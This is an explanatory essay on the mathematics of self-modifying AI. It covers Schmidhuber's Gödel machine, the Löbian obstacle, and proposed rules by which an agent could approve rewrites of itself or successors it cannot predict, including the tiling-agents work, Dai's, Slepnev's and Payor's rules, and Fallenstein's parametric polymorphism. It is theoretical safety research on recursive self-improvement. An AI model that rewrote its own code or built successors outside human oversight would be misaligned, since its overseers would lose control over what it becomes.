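Schmidhuber lists many kinds of rewrite that a proof might support. The machine might change how the solver and the searcher share the processor, or have the solver run experiments to learn about its surroundings. A machine with a life of 100 years might spend the first ten building faster hardware. It could also replace its utility function, but only if the replacement scored better according to the old one, so it could not install a function that gives huge rewards for nothing.

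The lever rewrite is easy to justify partly because it deletes the searcher, so no further proofs will affect what the machine does. Most useful rewrites would keep the searcher, and the machine would then also have to reason about later rewrites.

The machine might prove that a new version of one of the solver's subroutines always gives the same output as the old one in half the time. If the rewrite leaves the results and timing of the proof search unchanged, the same later rewrites occur whether or not the machine makes this one. The machine can therefore compare the two options without knowing whether those later rewrites are good. It only has to show that the solver gains more utility with the time it saves.

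Schmidhuber's own example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine of the proof searcher. He argues that this would surely be worth the few steps needed to make the change, whatever the exact utilities are. But a faster searcher finds target theorems sooner, which helps only if the rewrites they lead to are good. To rely on that, the machine would have to prove that if its axioms prove a target theorem, the theorem is true. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for target theorems it can already prove. It could still justify the faster subroutine by keeping the search on its old schedule and giving the saved time to the solver, but then it would not get the faster search that the change was meant to provide.

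The difficulty is greatest when the successor will find rewrites that the present machine would never find. These rewrites occur in only one of the two futures, so they no longer cancel out. The machine has to prove that they will be worth having, but it can establish only that the successor will have proved them useful. This is the Löbian obstacle again, with "this rewrite raises utility" in place of "this program is safe". The machine can trust the successor's proofs if the successor reasons in a weaker system whose soundness follows from the machine's axioms, but then each successor in the chain must use a weaker system than the last, as in the tower.

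Schmidhuber argues that the machine is protected against destructive later rewrites because it makes the first rewrite only after proving that it is useful, taking into account all its consequences, including the rewrites it makes possible. In this sense, all levels of self-improvement "are collapsed into one". The argument is correct for any target theorem that the machine has proved from sound axioms. But it does not show that the machine can prove such a theorem when its successor will also rely on its own proofs to rewrite itself.

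A relaxed version of the target theorem replaces "greater than" with "at least as great as", so the machine accepts any change that provably doesn't lower utility. If switching to an exact copy lost no reward, the machine would accept the switch, because the future would be the same either way. It wouldn't need to trust the copy's proofs. But this argument depends on the copy being exact, as with program A in the chocolate model, and doesn't extend to a successor that reasons differently.

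Schmidhuber accepts that even a machine with unlimited computing power must ignore every improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove, and that for some environments and utility functions it can never prove a target theorem. He says these limits "should not worry us" because humans cannot do much without a proof either. But people do act without proof when they adopt stronger axioms, or when they change a program because the new version did well in tests.

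The reply is more convincing for Rice's theorem, which rules out a general method for deciding what arbitrary programs compute. A machine with a limited life faces only a limited number of events, and it can skip the cases it cannot decide. The reply is less convincing for Löb's theorem, because that theorem affects the very successors that would continue the self-improvement.

### What the switching criterion leaves open

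In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff study programs that approve the construction of successors very similar to themselves. They object that the Gödel machine's criterion for switching is underspecified.

The inequality uses an expected value under μ, but the machine may know only that μ belongs to the set M. Switching might be better under some distributions in M and worse under others. Schmidhuber's formula does not specify whether the inequality must hold for every distribution in M, for a weighted average of them, or for the worst case, so the designer has to decide.

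It is also unclear what the right side refers to. At t₁ the bit has one value, and the formula requires the machine to work out what would happen if it had the other. If the bit were 0, the searcher could find the same proof again and propose the same switch a moment later. The right side would then measure the effect of a short delay, as in the lever example, and we would learn little from it about how the machine would do without switchprog.

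Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber ran into related problems when they tried to build the machine. They describe these in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, a paper in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2011), edited by Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks. The original target theorem does not specify how switchbit is connected to switchprog. It is also not obvious how the machine should store the environment, the distribution μ, the lifetime and the reward function in its memory. A sum over future time steps is awkward to compute because each step is an instruction that some program has yet to run.

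Their solution uses continuations. A continuation is a representation of what a program still has to do, such as "run A, then run C or D depending on the result of B". The revised target theorem compares two of them:

u(s, {wait until t; run switchprog}) > u(s, {run scheduler})

The scheduler alternates between the solver and the searcher, so the right side represents carrying on as usual. Both sides use the machine's current utility function. If the comparison used the function in the rewritten memory instead, the machine could justify a rewrite just because it installed a function that gave it a high score.

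The revision makes the comparison more definite and allows two ways of searching. The machine can generate a candidate and try to prove the inequality for that candidate, using a copy of its own state as a sandbox. Or it can derive theorems from the axioms until one has the right form. Neither method gives a reason to trust a successor's future proofs.

### How far the implementation got

As far as Steunebrink and Schmidhuber knew in 2011, nobody had built a full Gödel machine. Their own was still under construction. They had made a virtual machine, a program that imitates a computer, for a specially designed language in which running code can inspect and change itself. They also argued that adding a searcher to an existing solver is always harmless at first. If the searcher takes half the processing time, a computer twice as fast makes up for the loss. The solver keeps working even if the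 search never succeeds, so a Gödel machine does well on the fifth demand, that the task gets done.

Steunebrink gave a progress report two years later in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. The system, now called Sleight, translated programs from the language Scheme and ran them on the virtual machine. A running program could read and modify its variables, its own source code and the list of procedures it was executing. Sleight divided the work into very small blocks and allowed an interruption between any two. This gave a program about 50 million opportunities per second to inspect itself on an ordinary desktop computer.

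Steunebrink considered this part of the problem solved. The remaining part was to describe Sleight's operating rules inside a program that Sleight was running, so that the machine could prove things about itself. The rules were extremely simple, but Steunebrink named Löb's theorem as a possible hurdle.

Existing theorem provers were also a difficulty because they usually assume that the data they reason about doesn't change while they work. In a Gödel machine, that data includes the running theorem prover itself, which has limited resources. Sleight normally paused a process before inspecting it, which helps with reading the data but doesn't supply the proofs. Neither the 2011 paper nor the interview reports a machine that proved a target theorem and rewrote itself.

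Steunebrink, who was also working on a different kind of self-improving system, was not too optimistic that one could start a Gödel machine and simply wait. A system might need tests and corrections as it grows, much as children do. Schmidhuber's group has since approximated the Gödel machine with coding agents that edit their own code (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, 2026).

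### Whether a machine could find the proofs

The most common practical objection is that useful proofs are too hard to find. For example, suppose the original searcher uses proof techniques written in a language with 16 instructions, and gives a technique of n instructions a weight of 16⁻ⁿ. A technique of 30 instructions has a weight of about 10⁻³⁶. Even if that technique needs only 1,000 steps to write its proof, the search takes about 10³⁹ steps to produce it, which is more than 10²² years at a billion steps per second.

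Schmidhuber proves that this search has the best possible order of complexity, meaning it is slower than the fastest suitable technique by at most a constant factor. In the example, the constant is 10³⁶. The machine can in principle reduce this constant by rewriting its searcher, but it must first use the slow search to find a proof that the rewrite is worthwhile.

The design does not require this particular searcher, however. The optimality theorem holds for any initial searcher, and the proof instructions reject invalid steps whatever their source. A language model could therefore suggest the proofs, and their validity would not depend on the model's judgement.

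Schmidhuber answered in the 2000s that important proofs, such as that of the four colour theorem, already depended heavily on automated search. His argument is much stronger now, because in 2026 AI systems proved difficult theorems, and a proof checker such as Lean can verify those proofs line by line.

The claim that machines can't find difficult proofs is therefore no longer very convincing. Some of the proofs a Gödel machine needs are also purely mathematical. For example, proving that a new procedure does the same calculation in fewer operations is a good start on justifying a faster subroutine.

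However, better search can't find a proof of a target theorem that the axioms don't imply. Such theorems include those that Löb's theorem shows to be unprovable and those that depend on facts about the world that no axiom states.

### Where the axioms about the world come from

A theorem that a new procedure is faster typically counts operations in an idealised model. To derive a target theorem, which is about reward, from it, the machine would also need axioms about how long the procedure takes on its actual processor, including the time spent moving data in and out of memory, and about how its surroundings reward faster calculation.

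The hardware axioms are more manageable, because people design processors to follow a specification. But real hardware makes errors, so Schmidhuber suggests that a realistic Gödel machine should treat its own hardware as probabilistic. Its theorems would then hold only with some probability. This is relevant to the sixth demand, that the code that runs is the code the theorem describes.

Schmidhuber argues that any assumption about the environment precise enough for a scientific paper can be written as an axiom. That is plausible, but the axiom may still be false. A designer who wants to avoid false axioms can let M contain every computable distribution. For almost any rewrite, M then includes worlds where it lowers utility, so the machine can rarely prove that a rewrite helps in all of them. Taking a weighted average over M gives a definite answer, but one that depends on the weights. A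 narrower M supports more proofs but is more likely to leave out the real world.

One of Schmidhuber's examples is a robot that needs at least a litre of petrol an hour and has to find hidden depots before its tank runs dry. The axioms assume that the robot's surroundings come from the Speed Prior, a distribution that gives low probability to worlds that are hard to compute. From this the robot might prove that a new search strategy will lengthen its expected life, and a proof checker such as Lean could check every line of the proof. But the checker cannot test whether the depots really follow that distribution.

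## Acceptance rules that let the program accept itself

The chocolate model has no outside world that an axiom could describe wrongly, so only the logical difficulty remains. The program B accepts a successor when T proves it safe, and therefore rejects its own copy. Several people have proposed other rules. Below, X is the program that uses the rule under discussion. X always says yes to chocolate, and its rule may refer to X itself, which Kleene's recursion theorem allows. Y₀ is again a program that refuses chocolate.

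### Copies and near-copies

The simplest repair is to accept only an exact copy, as program A does. A is safe and accepts itself, but it rejects every improvement. In the discussion under *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, Fallenstein imagined that an unreliable part of the program suggests the candidate rewrites. A program with A's rule would accept only suggestions that changed nothing.

Wei Dai replied with a broader rule for Fallenstein's game, in which a player doubles down on the program that will play the next round. Dai's program AI_Q2(n) looks through the first n↑↑↑n theorems of PA(n). It doubles down on a program p if one of them states two things:

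- p never self-destructs.
- Whenever p doubles down on a program q, some AI_Q2(m) also doubles down on q.

AI_Q2(3) accepts AI_Q2(4), because the second condition holds with m = 4 for every q. It also accepts faster or shorter programs that provably make the same choices. In the tower, AI(7) could accept only programs at lower levels, but AI_Q2(3) can accept one at a higher level.

The rule is safe if every PA(n) is sound. Suppose AI_Q2(n) accepts p. Then p never self-destructs, and anything p accepts would also be accepted by some AI_Q2(m), so the same two facts hold for each later program in the chain. Dai's programs don't have to prove that the rule is safe. They only have to prove that p accepts nothing that every AI_Q2(m) would reject, which compares programs without involving the truth of T's theorems.

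Another participant asked what advantage the rising level had over a fixed system such as PA(ω), which contains the axioms of every PA(n). Dai agreed that it perhaps gave only "an illusion of self-improvement", since no program in the chain can get beyond PA(ω).

Fallenstein doubted that a program looking for a better successor should have to require the successor to do only what the program itself would do. Fallenstein wasn't confident about this objection, because the rule might still allow a series of better and better programs if they all approached the same ideal as n grew.

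### Is self-replacement a special case?

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already considered quining rules and put them aside. Yudkowsky explained in the same discussion that every rule they had looked at treated "modify self" and "do something in the environment" as different kinds of decision. A program using such a rule draws an arbitrary boundary around itself and applies a different standard of mathematical trust on each side. It can't choose its actions simply by their predicted consequences, and the rule doesn't cover a copy of the program built out of transistors.

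Dai's first reply was that an existing design, updateless decision theory, already avoids the special case. An agent using it chooses a complete policy, a table that lists an output for each input, instead of choosing one act at a time. Suppose the agent can either build a copy of itself or do nothing. By Löb's theorem, it can't prove from scratch that building the copy will do better than doing nothing. But it can assume that it follows a given policy, calculate the result, and repeat this for each policy. Its copies run the same code, so the assumption covers them too. The agent can therefore compare policies without first proving that a copy is trustworthy.

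Yudkowsky answered that this works when the parent knows the child's exact strategy. The Löbian obstacle arises when a parent has to trust a child in general.

Another participant disagreed and described a variant of Fallenstein's game. Quirrell encrypts each program with a key that takes longer to compute every round, and the player's time limit grows to match. The first program doesn't have time to compute the later keys, so it can't work out what its successors will do in those rounds. A quining rule still works, because each successor decrypts the program it receives and checks whether that program is equivalent to itself.

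I think this example shows that a quining program can approve a successor whose individual choices it can't predict. But it doesn't help with the copy made of transistors, and the successors gain only time, not a better way of judging candidates.

Dai also suggested that the problem might disappear for a program that could assign probabilities to mathematical claims it can't prove. It could then choose among successors with different proof systems by weighing each system's power against the risk that it is unsound, much as a person would. Yudkowsky couldn't see how calling a result uncertain would remove the Löbian issue, and Dai had no worked-out method.

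A later conversation with Dai led Slepnev to an example that makes Yudkowsky's objection harder to state. In *A cheating approach to the tiling agents problem*, an agent plays a fixed number of rounds. Each round it receives a program P and a limit of N computing steps. It must say what P returns and supply the code for the next round's agent. Running P takes more than N steps, but finding a proof in PA of what it returns takes far fewer. The final score is the number of correct answers.

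Slepnev's agent first ignores the question. Using PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, it searches for the subprogram that would earn the highest score if every copy of the agent ran it. One such subprogram looks for a proof in PA of what P returns, gives that answer, and names the original agent as successor. Every copy ignores its question at first, so they all choose the same subprogram, and the agent can prove this. It doesn't have to trust the proofs a copy finds in the stronger system, because it has already done the same reasoning.

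This agent chooses its answer and its successor in a single calculation, so it has no special rule for self-replacement. Slepnev still thought this was cheating, since it seemed like a roundabout way to quine, but couldn't identify a principle that would exclude it. The agent can also approve small changes to itself, such as removing an inefficiency that provably doesn't affect its choice of subprogram. Slepnev concluded that the next test problem should require real self-improvement as well as self-reproduction, but didn't know how to formalise that.

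### "If I am safe, then so is my successor"

Slepnev, in *Self-modification as a game theory problem* (2017), compares accepting a successor with cooperating with another program. In both cases a program needs assurance about another program that is too complex for it to understand fully. Refusing all successors corresponds to defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and accepting only identical code corresponds to cooperating only with exact copies. FairBot does better than this, because Löb's theorem lets it cooperate with programs written quite differently. This suggests looking for an acceptance rule that works in the same way, and *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* begins with the obvious attempt:

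**X accepts Y if and only if T proves "if X is safe, then Y is safe".**

X accepts itself, because "if X is safe, then X is safe" is a theorem of any system. Unfortunately, it also accepts every other program, whether or not T proves that program safe. To derive this, take any program Y and let P be the sentence "X accepts Y".

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P ↔ □(X is safe → Y is safe) | the definition of X |
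| 2 | P → (X is safe → Y is safe) | a safe program accepts only safe programs |
| 3 | □P → □(X is safe → Y is safe) | line 2, D1 and D2 |
| 4 | □P → P | lines 1 and 3 |
| 5 | P | line 4 and Löb's theorem |
| 6 | X is safe → Y is safe | lines 2 and 5 |

Line 6 is the theorem X searches for, so X accepts Y. Nothing in the derivation depends on what Y does, so we can replace Y with Y₀. X then accepts a program that refuses chocolate, so X is unsafe.

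T can use line 6 and the fact that Y₀ refuses chocolate to prove that X is unsafe. This makes the rule's condition easy to meet, because "If X is safe, then Y is safe" holds for every Y once X is unsafe, and X is unsafe because it accepts every Y. FairBot's condition is just that the opponent cooperates, with no "if" clause, so FairBot never cooperates with a program that always defects, as long as T is sound.

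In 2012, a participant in the discussion of Fallenstein's game proposed the same rule with a limit on proof length, then withdrew it after failing to show that the program was safe. Adding a limit doesn't fix the rule, because the version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs leads to the same collapse when the limit is large.

### Counting replacements

Slepnev's second attempt keeps the comparison between X and Y but makes it one replacement at a time. A program is safe for one step if it says yes to chocolate. It is safe for n + 1 steps if it says yes to chocolate and accepts only programs that are safe for n steps. A program is safe in the original sense exactly when it is safe for n steps for every n. The new rule is:

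**X accepts Y if and only if T proves "for every n, if X is safe for n steps, then Y is safe for n steps".**

The proof that X is safe goes by induction on n:

1. X says yes to chocolate, so it is safe for one step.
2. Suppose X is safe for n steps, and let Y be any program X accepts. By the rule, T proves that Y is safe for as many steps as X is.
3. **T is sound**, so what it proves about Y is true, and Y is safe for n steps.
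4. This holds for every Y that X accepts, so X is safe for n + 1 steps.

The third line of the proof uses an assumption that T can't prove, so T can't prove that X is safe, just as it couldn't for B. Unlike B, X can accept its own copy without such a proof. X needs only a proof in T that "for every n, if X is safe for n steps, then X is safe for n steps", which is immediate. X also accepts every program that T proves safe, and any modified version of itself that T can prove is safe for as many steps as X.

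The earlier collapse doesn't recur, because line 2 of the table no longer follows. If X accepts Y and X is safe for n + 1 steps, then Y is safe for n steps. But the rule requires Y to be safe for n steps assuming only that X is safe for n steps, which is a stronger condition. Y₀ already fails it at n = 1, because T proves that X says yes to chocolate and that Y₀ doesn't. So X accepts Y₀ only if T is inconsistent.

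One reader of Slepnev's post proposed a counterexample, a program Y that runs X to completion and then refuses chocolate. Y always takes longer than X to do anything, so T can prove that Y doesn't fail in fewer steps than X, yet Y is plainly unsafe. The reader was counting computing steps, but Slepnev replied that the steps are replacements. Failing in one step means refusing chocolate, and failing in two means accepting a program that refuses it. So Y fails at the first step, however long it takes to answer, and X rejects it.

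### Dai's subset rule

Dai sent Slepnev an alternative by email:

**X accepts Y if and only if T proves "Y says yes to chocolate, and Y accepts only programs that X accepts".**

This is essentially the rule of AI_Q2 with a single formal system. It is safe if T is sound, by the same argument as before. X accepts itself because X accepts only programs that X accepts.

Löb's theorem helps this rule. Suppose a program A accepts only exact copies of itself. Dai's program accepts A if and only if T proves that Dai's program accepts A, so the sentence "Dai's program accepts A" is equivalent to its own provability in T. Löb showed in 1955 that such sentences, called Henkin sentences, are provable, so Dai's program does accept A.

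Slepnev found a program that the step rule accepts and the subset rule rejects, but left it as a puzzle for readers. Here is one such program. Let Z say yes to chocolate if T is consistent, refuse it otherwise, and never accept a successor. Let Y always say yes to chocolate, accept Z if T is consistent, and accept no successor otherwise. Both programs can use the oracle to check whether T is consistent.

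T proves Y safe because Y accepts Z only when Z outputs yes, so the step rule accepts Y. For the subset rule, T would have to prove that if T is consistent, then Dai's program accepts Z. But Dai's program accepts Z only if T proves that Z outputs yes, which means that T proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, which T can prove, T can do this only if it is inconsistent. T would therefore have to prove "if T is consistent, then T is inconsistent", which amounts to proving its own inconsistency. A sound T doesn't do that, so Dai's program rejects Y.

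In the other direction, the step rule accepts everything the subset rule accepts. Call this claim R. Suppose T proves R. If Dai's program accepts some Y, then T proves that Y accepts only programs that Slepnev's program also accepts. Y is therefore safe for at least as many steps as Slepnev's program, so Slepnev's program accepts Y. So R is true if T proves it. This argument can be formalized in T, so T proves R by Löb's theorem. Slepnev's program therefore accepts Dai's as a successor. Dai's program rejects Slepnev's because Slepnev's accepts the Y of the last example.

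The example also bears on Fallenstein's complaint about successors that may do nothing new. Slepnev's program rejects Z because T can't prove that Z answers yes to chocolate, but it accepts Y, which will accept Z. A program with the step rule can thus hand over to one that accepts candidates the first would have rejected. Z is safe, so the step rule is wrong to reject it, and any other rule that requires T to prove that the successor answers yes will reject it too.

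### Proving that a proof will exist

James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* changes the property that T has to prove. B's copy is acceptable only if T can prove now that everything the copy ever accepts will be safe. Payor asks for less: T should prove now that whenever the copy accepts a program, there will be a proof that the program is fine. This leads to a new definition:

**X is good if X says yes to chocolate and, for every Y that X accepts, T proves that Y is good.**

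The definition of "good" can refer to itself because the word recurs only inside "T proves that …", where it is part of a sentence that T represents as a number. The diagonal lemma supplies a formula that refers to itself in this way. The definition of "safe" couldn't do this and had to use finite chains instead.

Let G be the program that says yes to chocolate and accepts Y if and only if T proves that Y is good. To accept its own copy, G needs a proof in T that G is good. G says yes to chocolate, so what remains is to prove that every program G accepts is provably good. We can set this beside what B would have needed:

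| Program | What T must prove for every Y |
|---|---|
| B | □(Y is safe) → Y is safe |
| G | □(Y is good) → □(Y is good) |

B's line is the reflection principle, which T cannot prove because of Löb's theorem. G's line has the same sentence on both sides, so T proves it immediately and G accepts its copy.

If T is sound, every good program is safe. A good program says yes to chocolate and accepts only programs that T proves are good. Since T is sound, those programs are good, and the argument repeats along the chain. Like Slepnev's proof, this argument assumes from outside T that T is sound.

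The converse fails, because a program may be safe even if T cannot prove this about its successors. But Payor argues that if T proves a program safe, T also proves it good. Suppose T proves X safe and X accepts Y. T can prove that X accepts Y, so it also proves Y safe. If "provably safe implies provably good" were a theorem of T, Y would be provably good, and T could then prove X good. The claim therefore follows from its own provability, which by Löb's theorem is enough to prove it. Payor calls this a sort of "bizarro induction", since the chain of programs may have no last member to start from.

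The argument has a gap for programs with an oracle, because it assumes that when X accepts Y, T can prove that it does. T can do this for any real program by reproducing the finite run that ended in acceptance. But the assumption fails for the program in the last example that accepts Z only if T is consistent. T proves that program safe but doesn't prove it good. If we leave oracles out and let programs search for proofs, Payor's claim holds, and G accepts everything B accepts. G also accepts B itself, as Payor says.

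A commenter on Payor's post objected that equations like the definition of "good" usually have many solutions. G would then trust its exact copy but not a variant built on another solution, which would make the rule as narrow as quining. The commenter soon withdrew the objection. By Löb's theorem, T proves that any two versions of "good" agree, because if T proved that they agree, they would have the same provable instances, and the definition would then make them agree.

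### Older versions of the same rule

Payor credits the idea to a commenter called Giles, who described it in 2012 under Fallenstein's post. Giles called a program "quasi-safe" if it satisfies an endless list of conditions:

- It doesn't self-destruct after 0 steps.
- PA proves that it doesn't self-destruct after 1 step.
- PA proves that PA proves that it doesn't self-destruct after 2 steps.

The list continues, with one more "PA proves" for each step. Giles expected that a stronger system could show that quasi-safe programs are safe, and that a program that accepts provably quasi-safe programs would itself be quasi-safe. Unfolding Payor's definition produces much the same list: a good program says yes to chocolate, T proves that its successors do, and T proves that T proves that *their* successors do.

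In a follow-up post, *How to cheat Löb's theorem*, Fallenstein suspected that Giles's idea might be equivalent to Dai's rule with plain PA. This is easy to check for Payor's version in the chocolate model, where "T proves that Y is good" means the same as "G accepts Y". By substitution, a program is good if it says yes to chocolate and accepts only programs that G accepts. G therefore accepts Y exactly when T proves that Y says yes to chocolate and accepts only programs that G accepts, which is Dai's subset rule.

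Payor wondered whether the new rule was a hack that amounted to some kind of quining, or something closer to real trust in a successor. I think it has any flaws that Dai's rule has, since it is the same rule worded differently.

### A successor that the rule still rejects

Payor gives an example of a reasonable program, H, that G rejects. H says yes to chocolate and accepts Y if T proves that *T proves* that Y is good. If T is sound, the extra layer doesn't affect safety, because whatever H accepts is provably good, therefore good, and therefore safe.

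To accept H, G needs a proof in T that everything H accepts is provably good:

□□(Y is good) → □(Y is good)

When Y is Y₀, the line becomes □□(0 = 1) → □(0 = 1), because T proves that Y₀ isn't good, which makes "Y₀ is good" equivalent to 0 = 1. If T proved this line, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove □(0 = 1), its own inconsistency. A sound T doesn't prove that, so G rejects H. G can avoid relying on T's soundness in the one place where accepting its own copy would require it, but G still doesn't assume in general that what T proves is true.

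Slepnev's rule does accept H. Suppose H accepts Y, and let W be a program that says yes to chocolate if T proves that Y is good, refuses otherwise, and accepts no successor. Since H accepts Y, T proves that W says yes, so Slepnev's program accepts W. If Slepnev's program is safe for two steps, W does say yes, which means that T proves Y good. Then G accepts Y, and so does Slepnev's program, which accepts everything Dai's rule accepts. This argument can be carried out in T, so T proves that H is safe for as many steps as Slepnev's program, which is all the step rule requires.

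One could also patch Payor's rule to allow any number of nested "T proves" layers. Payor thinks this would amount to assuming finitely many levels of soundness and expects it to bring its own difficulties. The original change worked because an extra "T proves" fit conveniently right before the successor's own search for a proof. Payor calls the result brittle for this reason, and would prefer a theory of self-trust from which the right placement followed, instead of having to be designed by hand.

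## Agents that build successors they cannot predict

A program in the chocolate model only answers offers of chocolate and accepts or rejects successors. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 model is closer to ordinary work. Their agent acts on its surroundings to achieve a goal, and building a successor is one of its possible actions. The same rule covers opening a valve and building a machine that will open valves, so the agent doesn't need the special rule for self-replacement that Yudkowsky disliked in quining.

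In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced the paper, Yudkowsky explains that the agents are called "tiling" because they and their shared goal form a repeating pattern, like tiles on a floor.

### Acting only on proof

The agent has two parts. A suggester proposes acts by any method. A verifier looks for a proof in T that the act is acceptable, and the agent performs the act only if the verifier finds one.

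Suppose the agent treats the water in a reservoir, and its goal G is that the water is fit to drink. An act is acceptable if it achieves G or leaves everything important as it was. Let OK stand for "G holds or nothing important has changed", and do(b) for "the agent performs act b". The action criterion is:

**For every act b: do(b) → □(do(b) → OK)**

So the agent adds a dose of chlorine only if T proves that adding this dose will turn out OK.

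Now the suggester proposes building a successor S, which will run the treatment from then on and follow the same criterion. The parent needs a proof that building S will turn out OK. Let P(b) be the sentence "if S performs b, then OK".

| Line | What the parent needs T to prove | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S performs b only if □P(b) | the code of S |
| 2 | if S never acts, then OK | the design of S |
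| 3 | □P(b) → P(b), for every act b | none available |
| 4 | if the parent builds S, then OK | lines 1, 2 and 3 |

The proof fails at line 3, which is the reflection principle for sentences about S's acts. By Löb's theorem, T proves □P(b) → P(b) only for acts where it already proves P(b). If T proved line 3 for every act b, it would also prove P(b) for every act, and S's verifier would approve even emptying a drum of poison into the reservoir.

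The parent could still approve S by working out in advance which acts S will perform and proving P(b) for each of them.

### The Vingean principle

A parent that can predict everything its successor S will do gains little by building it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require the parent to reason about S's acts only through general claims that begin "for every act S might perform". They call this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The parent may inspect the mechanism that drives S's valves and prove that no valve moves until S's verifier has found a valid proof, but it is not allowed to simulate S to see which valve will open.

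In the discussion under *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, Yudkowsky supports the principle with a counting argument. A parent that checks case by case has to consider every combination of sensor reading, action and world state. If these take s, a and w bits to write down, there are 2^(s + a + w) combinations.

A parent that can check a trillion cases, or about 2⁴⁰, can approve a successor only if s + a + w is at most 40. That would allow a 10-bit sensor reading, a choice among 32 acts, and a world with about 34 million states. Doubling the number of cases the parent can check adds only one bit to this total. The successor's size therefore grows only with the logarithm of the parent's capacity, and the parent cannot approve a successor with more memory than its own.

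A single proof about S's verifier would cover all these cases, but it has to go from "S proved that this act is OK" to "this act is OK", and Löb's theorem blocks that step. A parent that obeys the Vingean principle can't avoid this obstacle by predicting what S will do.

The paper also sets out a naturalistic principle that an agent should treat itself as part of the world it reasons about. The same criterion then applies whether the agent builds a successor from transistors or rewrites its own code.

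### A system with an unspecified constant

The paper's most useful way around the obstacle comes from Fallenstein's work on Quirrell's game, in which the programs AI(7), AI(6) and so on use up the levels of the tower one by one. Fallenstein proposed leaving the level unspecified.

The first version, PA_K, adds a symbol K to the language of PA. K names a number, but no axiom gives its value. For every sentence C that doesn't contain K, PA_K has the axiom "if PA(K) proves C, then C". If we read K as 7, these are the axioms that PA(8) adds to PA(7).

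A program is safe for n steps if no chain of programs that starts with it leads to self-destruction within n rounds. The program AI_K looks through the first 3↑↑↑3 theorems of PA_K and doubles down on p if one of them is "p is safe for K steps".

AI_K is safe if every level of the tower is sound. Replacing K with 7 throughout a PA_K proof that p is safe for K steps gives a proof in PA(8) that p is safe for 7 steps. The same substitution works for any other number, so p is safe for any number of steps.

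Fallenstein also needed PA_K to prove that AI_K is safe for K steps, and the first proof failed at this point. If AI_K accepts p, then PA_K proves "p is safe for K steps". Fallenstein replaced K with K − 1 to get a proof in PA(K) that p is safe for K − 1 steps, then used the axioms to conclude that p really is safe for K − 1 steps.

A commenter found that the substitution works for a definite number such as 7 but fails for K − 1, which has no known value inside PA_K. If K were 12, the proof in PA(12) would end with "p is safe for 11 steps", and if K were 40, the proof in PA(40) would end with "p is safe for 39 steps". Each axiom of PA_K covers one fixed sentence that doesn't contain K, so none covers a conclusion that changes with K.

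### The repaired system

*How to cheat Löb's theorem* replaces the tower with a system whose axioms refer to the system's own proofs. Fallenstein calls it PPT, for "parametric polymorphism trick". In programming, a polymorphic function is one that works on many types of data, such as a function that reverses a list whatever the list contains. A proof in PPT similarly works for every value of K. The new axioms are:

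**For every sentence C: if K > 0 and PPT proves C, then C holds with K − 1 in place of K.**

If PPT proves "p is safe for K steps", for example, and K is positive, then p is safe for K − 1 steps.

This version supplies a separate axiom for each program p, but the argument for self-acceptance needs one statement that covers all programs. Fallenstein fixed this by allowing a variable in C, so that a single axiom begins "for every x". The same change turns ordinary reflection into uniform reflection.

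The proof that PPT is sound uses induction on the number that K stands for:

1. If K is 0, the new axioms are true because their condition K > 0 is false.
2. Suppose all the axioms are true when K is n, and PPT proves C. Then C is true when K is n.
3. C with K − 1 in place of K is therefore true when K is n + 1.
4. So the new axioms are also true when K is n + 1.

Let X be the program that never self-destructs and doubles down on p if it finds a proof in PPT that p is safe for K steps. PPT is sound for every value of K, so anything X accepts is safe for n steps for every n, and X is therefore safe. X also accepts a copy of itself, because PPT proves each line in the table.

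| Line | PPT proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | if X accepts p, then PPT proves "p is safe for K steps" | the code of X |
| 2 | p is safe for K − 1 steps if K > 0 and PPT proves "p is safe for K steps" | axiom |
| 3 | if K > 0 and X accepts p, then p is safe for K − 1 steps | lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | X is safe for K steps | line 3, and X never self-destructs |

The proof is short and doesn't depend on how many theorems X searches, so X also accepts a version of itself that searches many more. X doesn't need to know which programs this successor will accept, so the proof satisfies the Vingean principle.

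### Why Löb's theorem does not apply, and what PPT can prove

If C doesn't contain K, replacing K with K − 1 leaves C unchanged. PPT then has the axiom "if K > 0 and PPT proves C, then C", which is the reflection principle with the added condition that K > 0. PPT can't prove K > 0, because all its axioms are true when K is 0.

The condition K > 0 can't be added as an axiom if the other axioms then refer to proofs in the enlarged system. That system would prove "if this system proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and so by Löb's theorem it would prove 0 = 1. Adding "K = 12" is harmless if the other axioms still refer to proofs in the old PPT. The new system then proves that PPT is consistent, but it has no such axioms about its own proofs, so this is again a case of a stronger system proving a weaker one consistent.

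The same reasoning shows that PPT proves a sentence without K only if PA proves it. If we replace K with 0 throughout the PPT proof of such a sentence, the added axioms begin "if 0 > 0", and PA proves them trivially. For the original PA_K, the corresponding limit is PA(1).

The hydra game shows a limit of PPT. A player cuts heads off a branching tree, which grows new branches after each cut. The player always wins eventually, whatever order they cut the heads in. PA proves this for hydras of each particular height but not for all heights at once. PA with uniform reflection proves it for all heights. PPT resembles uniform reflection but does not prove the result for all heights.

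A designer can start from a stronger system than PA, such as PA(ω), and add the same kind of axioms to it. Every program in the chain then has that system's strength. The chain never gets weaker, as the third demand on a replacement protocol requires, but it never gets stronger than the system the designer chose.

It is hard to say what K would mean to an agent that reasons in such a system. According to a reply in the discussion of *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, a later extension of the idea, the agent never learns anything about K's value and can always build a successor like itself. The limit on the number of steps exists only inside the proofs, so even an agent far down the chain would not find that K had run out and refuse to build another successor.

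The proof relies on the rounds of Quirrell's game, and Fallenstein wasn't sure it would carry over to an agent that maximizes expected utility. Dai asked for a problem that parametric polymorphism solves and quining doesn't. In *How to cheat Löb's theorem*, Fallenstein had no example and planned to try both techniques on a slightly harder toy problem.

### Theories that each trust the next

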